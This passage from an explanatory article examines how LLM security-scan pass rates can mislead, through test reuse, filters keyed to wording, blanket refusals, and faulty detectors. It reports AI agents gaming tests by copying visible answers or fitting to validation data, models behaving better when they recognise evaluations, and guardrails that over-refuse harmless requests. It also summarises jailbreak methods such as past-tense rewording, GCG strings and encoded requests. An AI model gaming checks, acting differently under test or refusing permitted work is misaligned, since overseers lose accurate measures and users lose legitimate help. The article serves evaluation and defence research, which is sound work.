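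Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder. They couldn't rule out that reuse had caused about the same drop in every classifier's score, which wouldn't change the ranking. Even so, the progress on these tests over a decade of tuning was clearly real.

Competitions on the website Kaggle allow a cleaner comparison. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, which determines the scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. Contestants don't know which items are in which part. Because the split is random, the two parts should be equally hard, and consistently higher scores on the public part are probably due to overfitting.

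In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested this in 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) and found little sign of it. One competition received more than 35,000 submissions, and its public and private scores still matched closely. Overfitting was somewhat more visible among the highest-scoring submissions, but it was typically less than one percentage point.

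Most of the competitions with large gaps had either very small test sets, in one case with a public part of only 90 items, or a split that wasn't really random. One had about 4,000 items, but all were brain recordings from the same seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test that many people will reuse.

Several explanations for why reuse did so little harm may each be partly right. Blum and Hardt suggest that people mostly pay attention to a new score when it clearly beats their previous best, so they ignore most of the noise they could have fitted. Mania and colleagues point to the similarity of the competing models. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that overfitting is harder when each question has many possible answers, as in ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

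### From image tests to security scans

These studies are reassuring for some teams that use scanners. A team is in much the same position as a Kaggle contestant if it sees only its total score, makes changes for reasons unrelated to particular prompts, and tests on 10,000 probes that really differ from one another. Reuse has probably inflated such a team's score by no more than a point or so.

A large garak run may send more than 10,000 prompts, but many of them are variations on a much smaller number of ideas. Most scans are therefore more like the competition with thousands of recordings from seven people than like ImageNet.

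Developers who scan their systems also get much richer feedback than Kaggle contestants, who got a single number per submission and never saw the correct answers during the competition. For most security probes, the developer knows before the scan that the system should refuse or ignore the attack. He may not know which prompts will appear, but he can read those too if the scanner is open source. Each attempt also has only two outcomes, pass or fail, so the test lacks the protection that comes from having many possible answers.

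*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) tests whether more detailed feedback makes overfitting worse. It considers benchmarks that score several criteria and show developers the best results so far under every possible weighting of those criteria. The test size needed for safe reuse can then grow exponentially with the number of criteria. The paper also reports deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks. On one of them, the Open LLM benchmark, the 90th-percentile gap between the leaderboard score and performance on held-out data was 11.9 points with the richer feedback and 3.5 points with a more restricted kind. With the richer feedback, the system in first place was never the best on held-out data. Because the attacks were deliberate, these results show what is possible rather than what is typical. But garak's feedback is also detailed, and it includes the failed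 prompts.

Chatbot developers can also change more than ImageNet researchers could. Recht and colleagues suggest that ImageNet models avoided serious overfitting partly because researchers all trained similar kinds of model in similar ways on a fixed set of training pictures. Few of the models they could produce this way would have done well on the test pictures and badly on others. Someone repairing a chatbot, however, can aim a fix at a single prompt.

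AI agents can also do this kind of narrow fitting, as the coding agents that copied visible test answers did. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that research agents pushed to maximise a validation score found strategies that stopped working once the agents lost access to individual validation examples. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), language models searching for better programs fitted those programs to the visible benchmark settings, although nobody had encouraged the models to cheat. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies date from 2019, when people did most of the tuning by hand and had less time and patience for such fitting than AI agents do.

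Even without overfitting, scans have a problem that Kaggle's contests didn't, because attackers don't sample at random. They try things until something works, then reuse it and tell others. Kaggle drew its private test items at random from the same source as the public ones, and Recht and colleagues, who call their own experiment a "benign environment", tried hard to match their new pictures to the old. Suppose the 3/n rule held for a clean scan of 200 probes and the true failure rate were at the 1.5% limit. Someone who tried 100 unrelated attacks of the same kind would still have a 78% chance of finding at least one that worked.

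## Ways to pass a probe without becoming safer

A probe's result depends on the guardrail, the model and the scanner's detector. A change to any of these can turn a fail into a pass without making real attacks much harder. The crudest such change is to block the exact text of the prompts that the system failed on.

### Filters that react to wording

A developer who has a table of failed prompts can set the filter to match more than exact copies. The filter might ignore capital letters and punctuation, or look for a phrase that many of the prompts share. This works especially well against probes built from a template, since one phrase may match hundreds of prompts. An attacker who words the same request differently still gets through.

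A guardrail based on a trained classifier learns from examples of attacks and harmless messages, and it may rely on words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore", "instructions" or "system prompt". It will stop some new attacks, but it may also block a customer who asks whether to ignore the instructions in an earlier email, or a teacher preparing a lesson on prompt injection. A scan that sends only attacks can't reveal these mistakes.

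The harmless messages that a guardrail blocks can easily outnumber the attacks it stops. Suppose it blocks 95% of attacks and 2% of harmless messages, and one message in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 messages, it will block 95 attacks and about 2,000 harmless messages, so more than 95% of what it blocks is harmless. If the developer makes the guardrail stricter, so that it blocks 99% of attacks and 10% of harmless messages, the scan will show an improvement of up to four points but not the increase in blocked harmless messages.

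Over-blocking can also be a deliberate choice. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with guardrails against misuse in biology, hacking and the development of advanced AI. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi estimated that they fire on about 5% of a user's natural queries, and described the range of biology questions that trigger them as sometimes comically broad. Those questions go to an older model, Opus 4.8. thezvi still defends the guardrails, because the practical alternative was for everyone to use the older model all the time. These guardrails look for dangerous subjects rather than prompt injection, but they involve the same trade-off between blocking threats and allowing legitimate use, and a company can only make it sensibly if it measures both.

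### Refusing everything

A developer can also train a model, or instruct it in the system prompt, to refuse whenever there is any doubt. An extreme case is Blank, a target garak includes for testing the scanner itself, which returns an empty string whatever the prompt. Detectors that search replies for signs of malware, slurs or nonexistent software packages find nothing, so Blank passes those probes even though it isn't a language model.

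A model that returns empty replies may pass even the prime-number test that GPT-3.5 failed. If the "DontStartNo" detector flags replies that begin with "No", as its name suggests, it would not flag an empty one.

garak's *Basic test* guide shows Blank scoring 10 out of 10, but this says nothing about Blank. The example uses a detector that returns a pass for any reply, because the purpose is to check that the software runs.

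NVIDIA notes that Blank fails any test that requires an output, such as probes that make a contentious claim and pass the model only if it refutes the claim. These probes require an answer because a user who isn't corrected may go on believing a falsehood. Detectors that look for a missing refusal should also fail Blank, since an empty reply contains no refusal, even though it does no harm. A program that answered every prompt with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would pass these detectors and probably score higher than Blank.

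Blank replies can also happen by accident. Mindgard, a security company with its own scanner, warns in *Empty Output* that blank replies may lead to misclassification, and advises users to check that their application is responding correctly. An application with a broken connection could look well defended on many probes.

Few developers would ship a chatbot that refuses everything, but one that refuses too much is more plausible. Suppose a model withstands 85% of attacks and wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests. The developer then makes it refuse, at random, half of the requests it would otherwise have answered. The pass rate rises to 92.5%, but the model now refuses 51% of harmless requests and is no better at distinguishing them from attacks.

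Refusing more does lower the underlying risk somewhat, but if the refusals are random, the reduction is smaller than the score suggests. If a model randomly refuses half of all requests, an attack that used to work every time still has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. The reduction may also be temporary. If users complain and the developer relaxes the refusals, the score will no longer describe the system in use.

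### Replies that satisfy the detector

Some of garak's keyword detectors flag a reply that contains a certain string. One of them looks for "[DAN]", the label a model is supposed to put on its unrestricted answers under a "Do Anything Now" jailbreak. Others flag a reply that lacks a string, such as a phrase of refusal. A classifier estimates how likely a reply is to be toxic, for example, and the scanner flags replies above some threshold. Other scanners have a general-purpose language model judge replies according to written instructions.

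Brokman and colleagues collected examples of mistakes by both rules and language-model judges. A keyword rule in Giskard treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply offering to produce unethical content. A rule in garak missed a jailbroken reply because the model had left out a colon. Another reply first refused, then explained how to hide one's tracks online. A language-model judge recognised the harmful part but passed the reply because it also contained a refusal.

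There were also false alarms. In Giskard, a judge model marked a plain refusal to help hack a school's computers as a failure because it didn't give users a way to report problems, a requirement that another model in the pipeline had invented.

A developer can exploit the attacks a scanner misses without knowing about them. If the developer trains a model by rewarding replies that pass, the model may learn to refuse more attacks, but it may also learn to comply after giving a moral warning that contains the words the scanner looks for. A developer could get a similar effect with one line of code that deletes the DAN label from every reply before it reaches the scanner. Every reply would then pass the detector that looks for that label, with the rest of its content unchanged.

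To measure the errors, Brokman and colleagues labelled more than a thousand replies by hand and compared their labels with those of the four scanners. In the worst case, garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%. They also calculated a margin of error for each reported attack success rate. For jailbreaks on GPT-4o, it was 16.8% for garak, 14.3% for CyberSecEval, 8.9% for PyRIT and 3.1% for Giskard.

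Some margins of error were larger than the scores. CyberSecEval measured a 10% success rate for its code-generation attacks on the model Command R, with a margin of 19.3%. Scanners with language-model judges were more reliable on average, but one of them, PyRIT, measured a 9% success rate for attacks spread over several messages to Llama 3, with a margin of 22.7%. That test had only 20 prompts.

These figures are for 2024 versions. garak's developers now grade many of their detectors on replies that people and language models have labelled, as garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains. *Precision* is the share of flagged replies that really are failures, and *recall* is the share of real failures that the detector flags. The grade depends on the F1 score, which combines the two:

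F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector with an F1 above 0.8 is rated "excellent", and one at 0.2 or below is rated "critical". For detectors that search for a fixed marker, such as the DAN label, a low score may not mean the rule is faulty, according to garak. The model may have given in to the jailbreak without printing the marker, a case the rule was not designed to catch. The pass rate still doesn't count that attack as a success.

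When few replies are bad, most of an excellent detector's hits can be false alarms, as with the strong model described earlier. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad replies and also flags 10% of good ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its precision is 90% and its F1 is 0.9. A strong model might give only 20 bad replies in 1,000. The detector will flag 18 of them, along with 98 good ones. Its precision falls to 16% and its F1 to 0.26, which garak would grade as "poor". The scanner will report an attack success rate of 11.6%, although the true rate is 2%.

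Someone who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them. If t is the true attack success rate, r the detector's recall and f the share of good replies that it flags, the reported rate q is

q = r t + f (1 − t), so t = (q − f) / (r − f).

In the example, (0.116 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) gives the correct 2%. But the correction works only if the detector has the same error rates on this system as on the benchmark. If the developer has, knowingly or not, fitted the system's replies to the detector and halved the detector's recall to 45%, the scanner will report 10.7%. The formula will give a rate of about 0.9%, although the true rate is still 2%.

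A recent human audit found very large errors in two automatic judges that researchers use to score jailbreaks. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used Granite Guardian and a HarmBench classifier to score about four million replies from a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Granite flagged 4.4% of the replies and HarmBench 0.3%, so the choice of judge alone changed the attack success rate about fifteenfold. For the audit, 500 of the replies were labelled by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, and a reply counted as harmful even if it gave only part of what the prompt requested.

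| Measure in the audit | Granite Guardian | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged replies that were harmful | 14% | 79% |
| Share caught, among harmful replies that either judge flagged | 85% | 30% |

Granite looks much better than HarmBench on the second row, but that row leaves out harmful replies that both judges missed. Of 96 replies that both had passed, 3 were harmful. If that share holds for all 3.8 million such replies, both judges missed about 119,000 harmful ones, while at least one judge flagged roughly 29,000. Granite would then have caught under 20% of all harmful replies. This estimate is very rough because it rests on three replies, but even at 1%, the low end of the audit's range, the judges would have missed more harmful replies than they flagged.

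Biroli studied one small model with random noise added to its inputs, so these percentages probably don't apply to other systems. But they show that a judge can raise mostly false alarms and still miss a great deal.

### Models that recognise a test

A pass rate can mislead even when the filters and detectors work properly. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score measures behaviour that attackers won't encounter.

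Public probes are probably easy to recognise. Their text circulates online and may be in the training data, and they usually arrive without the history and clutter of a real conversation. Some evidence comes from *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which used simple classifiers to read the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The classifiers could separate test prompts from prompts in real use. They also sorted current safety tests correctly, which suggests that the model already represents those tests as artificial.

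The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models before release. Its December 2026 post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the post (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

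The 96% is a problem for scanners because AISI's tests are much more elaborate than a list of published jailbreaks, so a model that suspects them is unlikely to mistake a scan for ordinary use. But considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and a model that believes it is in a test may still behave as usual. The figure also needs a comparison with real use, since a model that suspected a test in 96% of its real conversations too could not save its good behaviour for tests. And AISI was testing how an agent behaves, whereas most scanner probes test how a model responds to a hostile message.

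A model can recognise a test without saying so, so counting its remarks about being tested can understate how often it does. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.

There is less evidence about how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts of Mythos 5.2's tests with access to the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

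Two experiments suggest that models behave better when they are aware of being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that reducing models' awareness of tests increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness decreased it.

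In these experiments the misbehaviour came from the model, and the test was whether it would restrain itself. In a scan the hostile text comes from outside, so it matters what the model has recognised. If it refuses a famous jailbreak because it recognises the text, the pass is real but covers only that text. If it refuses because the conversation has no history or the system prompt is blank, a real attacker won't trigger the same caution, yet the pass rate counts both refusals the same way.

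### What to measure beside the pass rate

To detect over-blocking and over-refusal, the developer should run a set of harmless requests alongside every scan, on the same version of the system and with the same settings. Some should come from ordinary use, and others should contain words common in attacks. The scorer should check for useful answers as well as refusals, because an empty reply contains no refusal. In the earlier example of random refusals, the pass rate rises, but the gap between the share of attacks withstood and the share of harmless requests refused falls from 83 points to 41.5. By the 3/n rule, finding no refusals in a fair sample of 300 harmless requests would put the rate of wrong refusals below 1%.

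Testing the guardrail separately helps. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* calculates a guardrail's precision and recall on labelled examples, though precision will look too high if attacks are much more common in the examples than in real use. Scanning the application with the guardrail switched off shows how much of the pass rate depends on it. Brokman and colleagues point out that garak works with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which makes such comparisons easier. A large drop in the pass rate is a reason to try other wordings against the filter, but it isn't necessarily a bad sign.

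To check the detectors, someone has to read a sample of replies that includes some that passed. A developer who reads only the hit log can find false alarms but not missed attacks. The full report file contains both hits and passes. The reader shouldn't know the detector's verdict in advance and should set aside doubtful cases, as the audit of the two judges did with 37 of its 500 replies. If 100 randomly chosen passes include no harmful replies, the true share could still be as high as 3%, or 300 harmful replies in a scan with 10,000 passes.

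To check whether a model passes because it recognises the scan, testers can send the same attacks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, with a realistic system prompt, earlier messages and working tools. AISI has built software that simulates realistic deployment environments for this reason. A lower pass rate in the realistic setting suggests that the ordinary scan overstates the model's safety, provided that the extra material doesn't make the attacks stronger in some other way. A simpler check is to add a line announcing a test, as in the Fable experiment, and see whether the pass rate rises. If it doesn't, the model may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised the scan without being told.

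## When training on known attacks protects against new ones

Training a model to refuse the prompts it failed on will probably improve its score on the next scan. It is an open question whether this also protects against other attacks, and there is good evidence on both sides.

### What a model can learn from a failed probe

Suppose a probe hides a request for malware inside a role-play, and the developer trains the model to refuse it. A tester can then reword the probe, make the same request using another family of attacks (such as encodings), or use the role-play to request something else, such as a plan for fraud. Whether the model refuses these new probes depends on what it learned from the training.

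| What the model learned | Reworded probe | New attack family | New goal | Harmless role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact prompts | Fails | Fails | Fails | Answers |
| The attack family | Withstands | Fails | Withstands | May refuse |
| The policy on what to refuse | Withstands | Withstands | Withstands | Answers |
| Caution about everything | Withstands | Withstands | Withstands | Refuses |

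"Fails" means the model does no better than before the training. Only the last column distinguishes a model that has learned the policy from one that refuses too much. A model could also learn only the topic, and refuse to write malware in any setting while still helping with the fraud. Real models fall between these cases, so researchers report rates.

### The past-tense attack

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) that many leading models at the time refused harmful requests but answered when asked how people used to do the same things. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark in this way, and tried 20 different rewordings of each. The attack on a request succeeded if a judge model found at least one of the 20 replies unsafe.

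| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 as judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 as judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 70B as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% |

The 20 tries explain part of the increase, but the first try alone worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. Generous judging probably explains another part. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same grading method, with the smaller GPT-4o mini as judge, on 330 replies that contained no obvious refusal. Only 40% of the replies it flagged gave a complete answer to the harmful question. A judge is more likely to misread a vague answer about history than a plain refusal, so this inflates the figures for past-tense requests more than those for direct requests. But the Llama-3 judge, whose instructions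 required specific harmful details, still counted the attack as successful on 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well, succeeding on 61% of requests to GPT-4o and only 5% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An unfamiliar tense therefore doesn't fully explain why rewording works. The models may also treat questions about history as harmless.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried an older attack, GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to a request. They used strings that an earlier project had optimised on a different model. With Llama-3 as judge, the strings worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. The past-tense attack worked on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. A scanner with only the GCG strings would have reported a 46-point improvement, even though GPT-4o was more vulnerable to the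 past-tense attack.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion easily closed the gap by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with ordinary conversations. They then tested it on the other 50 requests. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to zero, but wrong refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. With 2% refusals, the attack still worked on 24% of requests, but wrong refusals rose only to 6%.

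The protection carried over to new goals, so the model had learned more than the exact prompts. But it may have learned only to refuse requests phrased in the past tense. The experiment doesn't show whether this is the case, because the tests didn't include other families of attack or ordinary questions about history.

### Known attacks on newer models

garak now has PastTense and FutureTense probes, which cite the study, so a developer can train on this attack like any other. Some recent models still do badly on it. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B withstood 46 of 256 past-tense attempts, or 18%. In a companion AVID report, the same model withstood 40% of future-tense attempts. AVID gives a past-tense figure of 15% for Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct. The probes' main detector seems, from its name, to look for the opening words of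 a refusal. If so, it also counts harmless history lessons as failures, and the models may be safer than these scores suggest.

By 2025, stronger models had become better at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI (2025) ran its safety tests on its own models and Anthropic's, and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better than Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, o3 was more resistant to past-tense jailbreaks in particular. Some of the difference between the companies came from grading errors, and in one scenario Claude matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for them. These results can't show whether o3 had learned the policy or just seen more questions in the past tense. The idea behind the attack still works. In *PAST2HARM*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) used it successfully on current image generators, with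 a program that strengthens the historical framing after each refusal.

Other published attacks show a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues re-tested 11 of them on 12 GPT and Llama models and found that they generally work less well on newer models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) likewise notes that the latest models defend better against GCG's strings, but that people can still get past their defences over several turns of conversation. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed templates were the weakest of four families of attack on both models.

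Progress against one family of attacks can also reverse. In the same red-team study, one-shot persuasion worked in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 but 7.63% on its successor, Fable 5.1.

### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers met this problem earlier in image recognition, where pixel changes too small to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Some tried to prevent this by training the classifier on pictures altered by a quick attack, or on altered pictures prepared in advance. The classifiers learned to handle those pictures but often failed when an attacker spent longer searching for changes that would fool them, or ran the search against the newly trained classifier.

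A better method generates the attacks during training. At every step, an algorithm looks for the small change to each picture that would most mislead the current classifier, which then trains on the altered picture. This makes classifiers harder to fool, but mostly with changes of the kind and size used in training. They also tend to lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) cites the researcher Nicholas Carlini's verdict that a decade of work and thousands of papers on the problem yielded "limited progress".

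The language model R2D2 shows a similar limit. Its developers trained it specifically to resist GCG, which uses strange strings of characters. The past-tense attack, which uses ordinary English questions, still succeeded on 98% of requests.

### A few examples of each attack

Peng and colleagues doubt that developers can make a model resist every jailbreak in advance. They propose watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each whole class after seeing a few examples. To test this, they gave defences one or a few successful examples of each of six attack strategies, then tried new attacks that used the same strategies, along with variants the defences had not seen. For the strategy of hiding requests in a code, for instance, the examples used a Caesar cipher or numerical character codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code.

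A language model first expanded the examples into about 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, aimed at different harmful goals. The best defence fine-tuned a guardrail on these attacks. With one original example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the strategies in the examples and by 93.6% for unseen variants, averaged over three target models. The tests also used new harmful requests. Wrong refusals rose only slightly, partly because Peng and colleagues set the guardrail's threshold to keep its original refusal rate.

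Another defence used a language model to write text-matching patterns from the same examples. With one example per strategy, it cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effect on the unseen variants than the fine-tuned guardrail did. A scan that repeated only the known attacks would have understated the difference between the two defences.

Peng and colleagues call the unseen variants "out-of-distribution", but the defences had already received an example of each of the six strategies. The test is therefore harder than one that only rewords known probes, but easier than one that uses a new family of attacks. The attackers also didn't adapt to the updated guardrail, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew how it worked might get around it.

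### Transfer to new families

A stricter test leaves a whole family of attacks out of the training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does this for attacks that try to make an application reveal its system prompt. The experiment trained a detector on three of four attack methods, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until each method had been left out once. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the attacks every time, with no false alarms. But all four methods have the same goal, so the detector may have learned to recognise only attempts to extract a system prompt. Results this close to perfect also suggest the attacks were easy to tell from the harmless prompts.

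In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) changed both the goal and the attack family between training and testing. They trained two open models on 100 harmful requests without any jailbreak wording, then tested them on 100 other requests inside various jailbreaks. They compared ordinary refusal training with "unlearning", which makes the harmful answers themselves less likely.

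Ordinary refusal training helped with new requests but helped much less against new kinds of attack. On plain requests, Mistral 7B's failure rate fell from 63% to 25% for requests used in training and from 67% to 34% for new ones. But GCG still worked on 84% of the new requests, compared with 87% before training, and PAIR, in which a second model keeps revising the prompt, worked on 65%, down from 73%.

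Training with Safe Unlearning on the same 100 requests reduced these figures to 5% for GCG and 26% for PAIR. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method generalises because harmful answers resemble one another more than harmful prompts do. The answers may share steps, opening phrases and internal representations in the model.

The method also made both models refuse more harmless requests. The refusal rate on these requests rose from 2.8% to 7.2% for Mistral and from 4% to 29.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, so some of Llama's protection may have come from general caution. Another method, Circuit Breaker, gave Llama similar protection with a refusal rate of only 5.2% on harmless requests, but attacks designed for Circuit Breaker have since been much more successful.

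### Training attacker and defender together

Joint training applies the better method from image recognition to language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model at the same time. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request without changing its meaning, and the defender replies. A judge model compares pairs of replies, and the attacker and defender both learn from these comparisons.

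The attacker gains when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the defender can't do well by refusing everything. The defender also keeps facing new attacks, because the attacker adapts to it.

The training requests came from a dataset called WildJailbreak, and the attacks in the table came from other sources. The attacks in the first three rows were ready-made, while PAIR and GCG searched for new attacks against each finished model. The last row covers harmless WildJailbreak requests that look like attacks.

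| Test | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| WildGuardTest attacks | 38.6% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 2.1% |
| "Do Anything Now" attacks | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 30.1% |

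Most of these reductions are large, and they hold for attack families that the attacker never copied from a list. Qwen's wrong refusals increased only slightly. Llama's results are more mixed. It refused nearly a third of the harmless requests that looked like attacks, yet the old "Do Anything Now" prompts still worked 42% of the time. A model can evidently become more cautious and more robust overall without learning to resist a well-known family of attacks.

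An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, has one model play both attacker and defender. It reduced Qwen's failure rate on HarmBench from 31.6% to 16.8% but made no difference on the "Do Anything Now" prompts. Paulus and colleagues argue that using one model for both roles mixes up the two objectives and makes the attacks less varied.

### Features of a fix that predict transfer

Variety in the training examples usually helps, but the number of attack methods is a poor measure of it. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trained a defence on two or three of five known methods and then tested it on unseen ones. The defence did especially well after training on ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, and less well after PAIR and FlipAttack, possibly because some methods produce more varied prompts than others. ReNeLLM, for example, nests requests in several kinds of task and translates or misspells words. By the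 same reasoning, a hit log with 20 prompts from one template gives a developer little more to learn from than a single prompt would.

Training on a variety of attacks matters less for some defences. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another. When trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding GCG and human-written jailbreaks to the training raised this to 96.6%. As with unlearning, a few plain examples may be enough if the defence uses something the model already represents about harm.

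Generating variants of known attacks is an easy way to add variety to the training data. In the Rapid Response experiments, the fine-tuned guardrail let through 12% of attacks when trained on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% when trained on 1,000 generated attacks per strategy. For the text-matching patterns, the variants only about halved the attack success rate. Using a stronger model to write the variants also helped the guardrail, though less consistently. The number of variants is therefore a useful sign of protection against new attacks only if the defence can generalise from them.

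For joint training, the range of attacks that the attacker can produce matters more than whether it keeps learning. Paulus and colleagues also trained Qwen against an attacker that learned the required format but never got better at jailbreaking. The attack success rate on HarmBench was almost the same, at 5.1% instead of 4.7%, though it rose from 10.3% to 15.0% on the "Do Anything Now" prompts. Having the judge score replies one at a time, instead of comparing them, raised the HarmBench rate more, to 14.1%. Paulus and colleagues think separate scores are easier for models to exploit, which would mean that the training is itself subject to Goodhart's law.

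The study's attacker writes only readable text, so it can't produce strings like GCG's. GCG was also the attack that worked best on the trained Qwen model. It was the only one of the three search attacks on which Self-RedTeam did better, though only slightly, at 23.4% against 25.3%.

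## Telling overfitting from a harder test

The obvious way to look for overfitting is to test whether a system does worse on new attacks than on familiar ones. The *generalisation gap* is the system's score on familiar attacks minus its score on comparable new ones. A guardrail that stops 95% of a scanner's attacks and 80% of comparable new ones has a gap of 15 percentage points.

Making new prompts comparable to the old ones is difficult. The new prompts may be harder, cover other topics, use other attack families or include fewer harmless requests. Any of these differences can produce a gap between the old and new scores, even if the system's developer has never seen the scanner. New prompts that are too easy can hide a gap caused by overfitting. If testers write attacks for a particular system, as CAISI has done, a drop in its score is weak evidence of overfitting, because those attacks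 are supposed to be stronger.

### Ten guardrails and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and ordinary chatbot conversations. Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Most of Young's prompts put the request in a plausible setting, such as academic research or a company's security test. Young ran each prompt through each guardrail once and counted the verdict as correct if the guardrail blocked a harmful prompt or allowed a harmless one.

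Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell from 56.2% to 49.7%, the smallest drop among the nine guardrails in the comparison, which omits the tenth. Young concluded that guardrails should be judged mainly by how well they generalise, and named contaminated training data as a possible cause of the drops.

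Young reports a margin of error of 8.2 points on the new prompts. He acknowledges that, because he wrote them himself, they may favour the kinds of attack he expected to work. He also accepts that he can't prove contamination, since the guardrails may have adapted to a style of prompt or may just be worse at handling the new kind.

Some of the paper's counts conflict. The text gives 21 prompt categories and a diagram gives 12. The new prompts supposedly fall into nine categories, but the paper lists only eight. The rows of the dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445. The table's totals, 935 harmful prompts and 510 harmless ones, do fit the published accuracy figures.

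### The harmful prompts on their own

By those totals, the public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, so 38% of it is harmless. The new set has 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones, or 7%. A program that learned nothing and allowed every prompt would score 38% on the first set and 7% on the second, a gap of more than 30 points.

Young doesn't report how each guardrail did on the harmful prompts in each set, but his totals limit the possible scores to a narrow range. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% (767) of all 935 harmful prompts. It also classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Ten of the new prompts were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29–36%. It therefore caught 718 to 728 of the 800 public harmful prompts, or 90–91%. The last two columns of the table show the results of this calculation, which is not Young's, for all nine guardrails.

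| Guardrail | All public prompts (published) | All new prompts (published) | Harmful public prompts (recalculated) | Harmful new prompts (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
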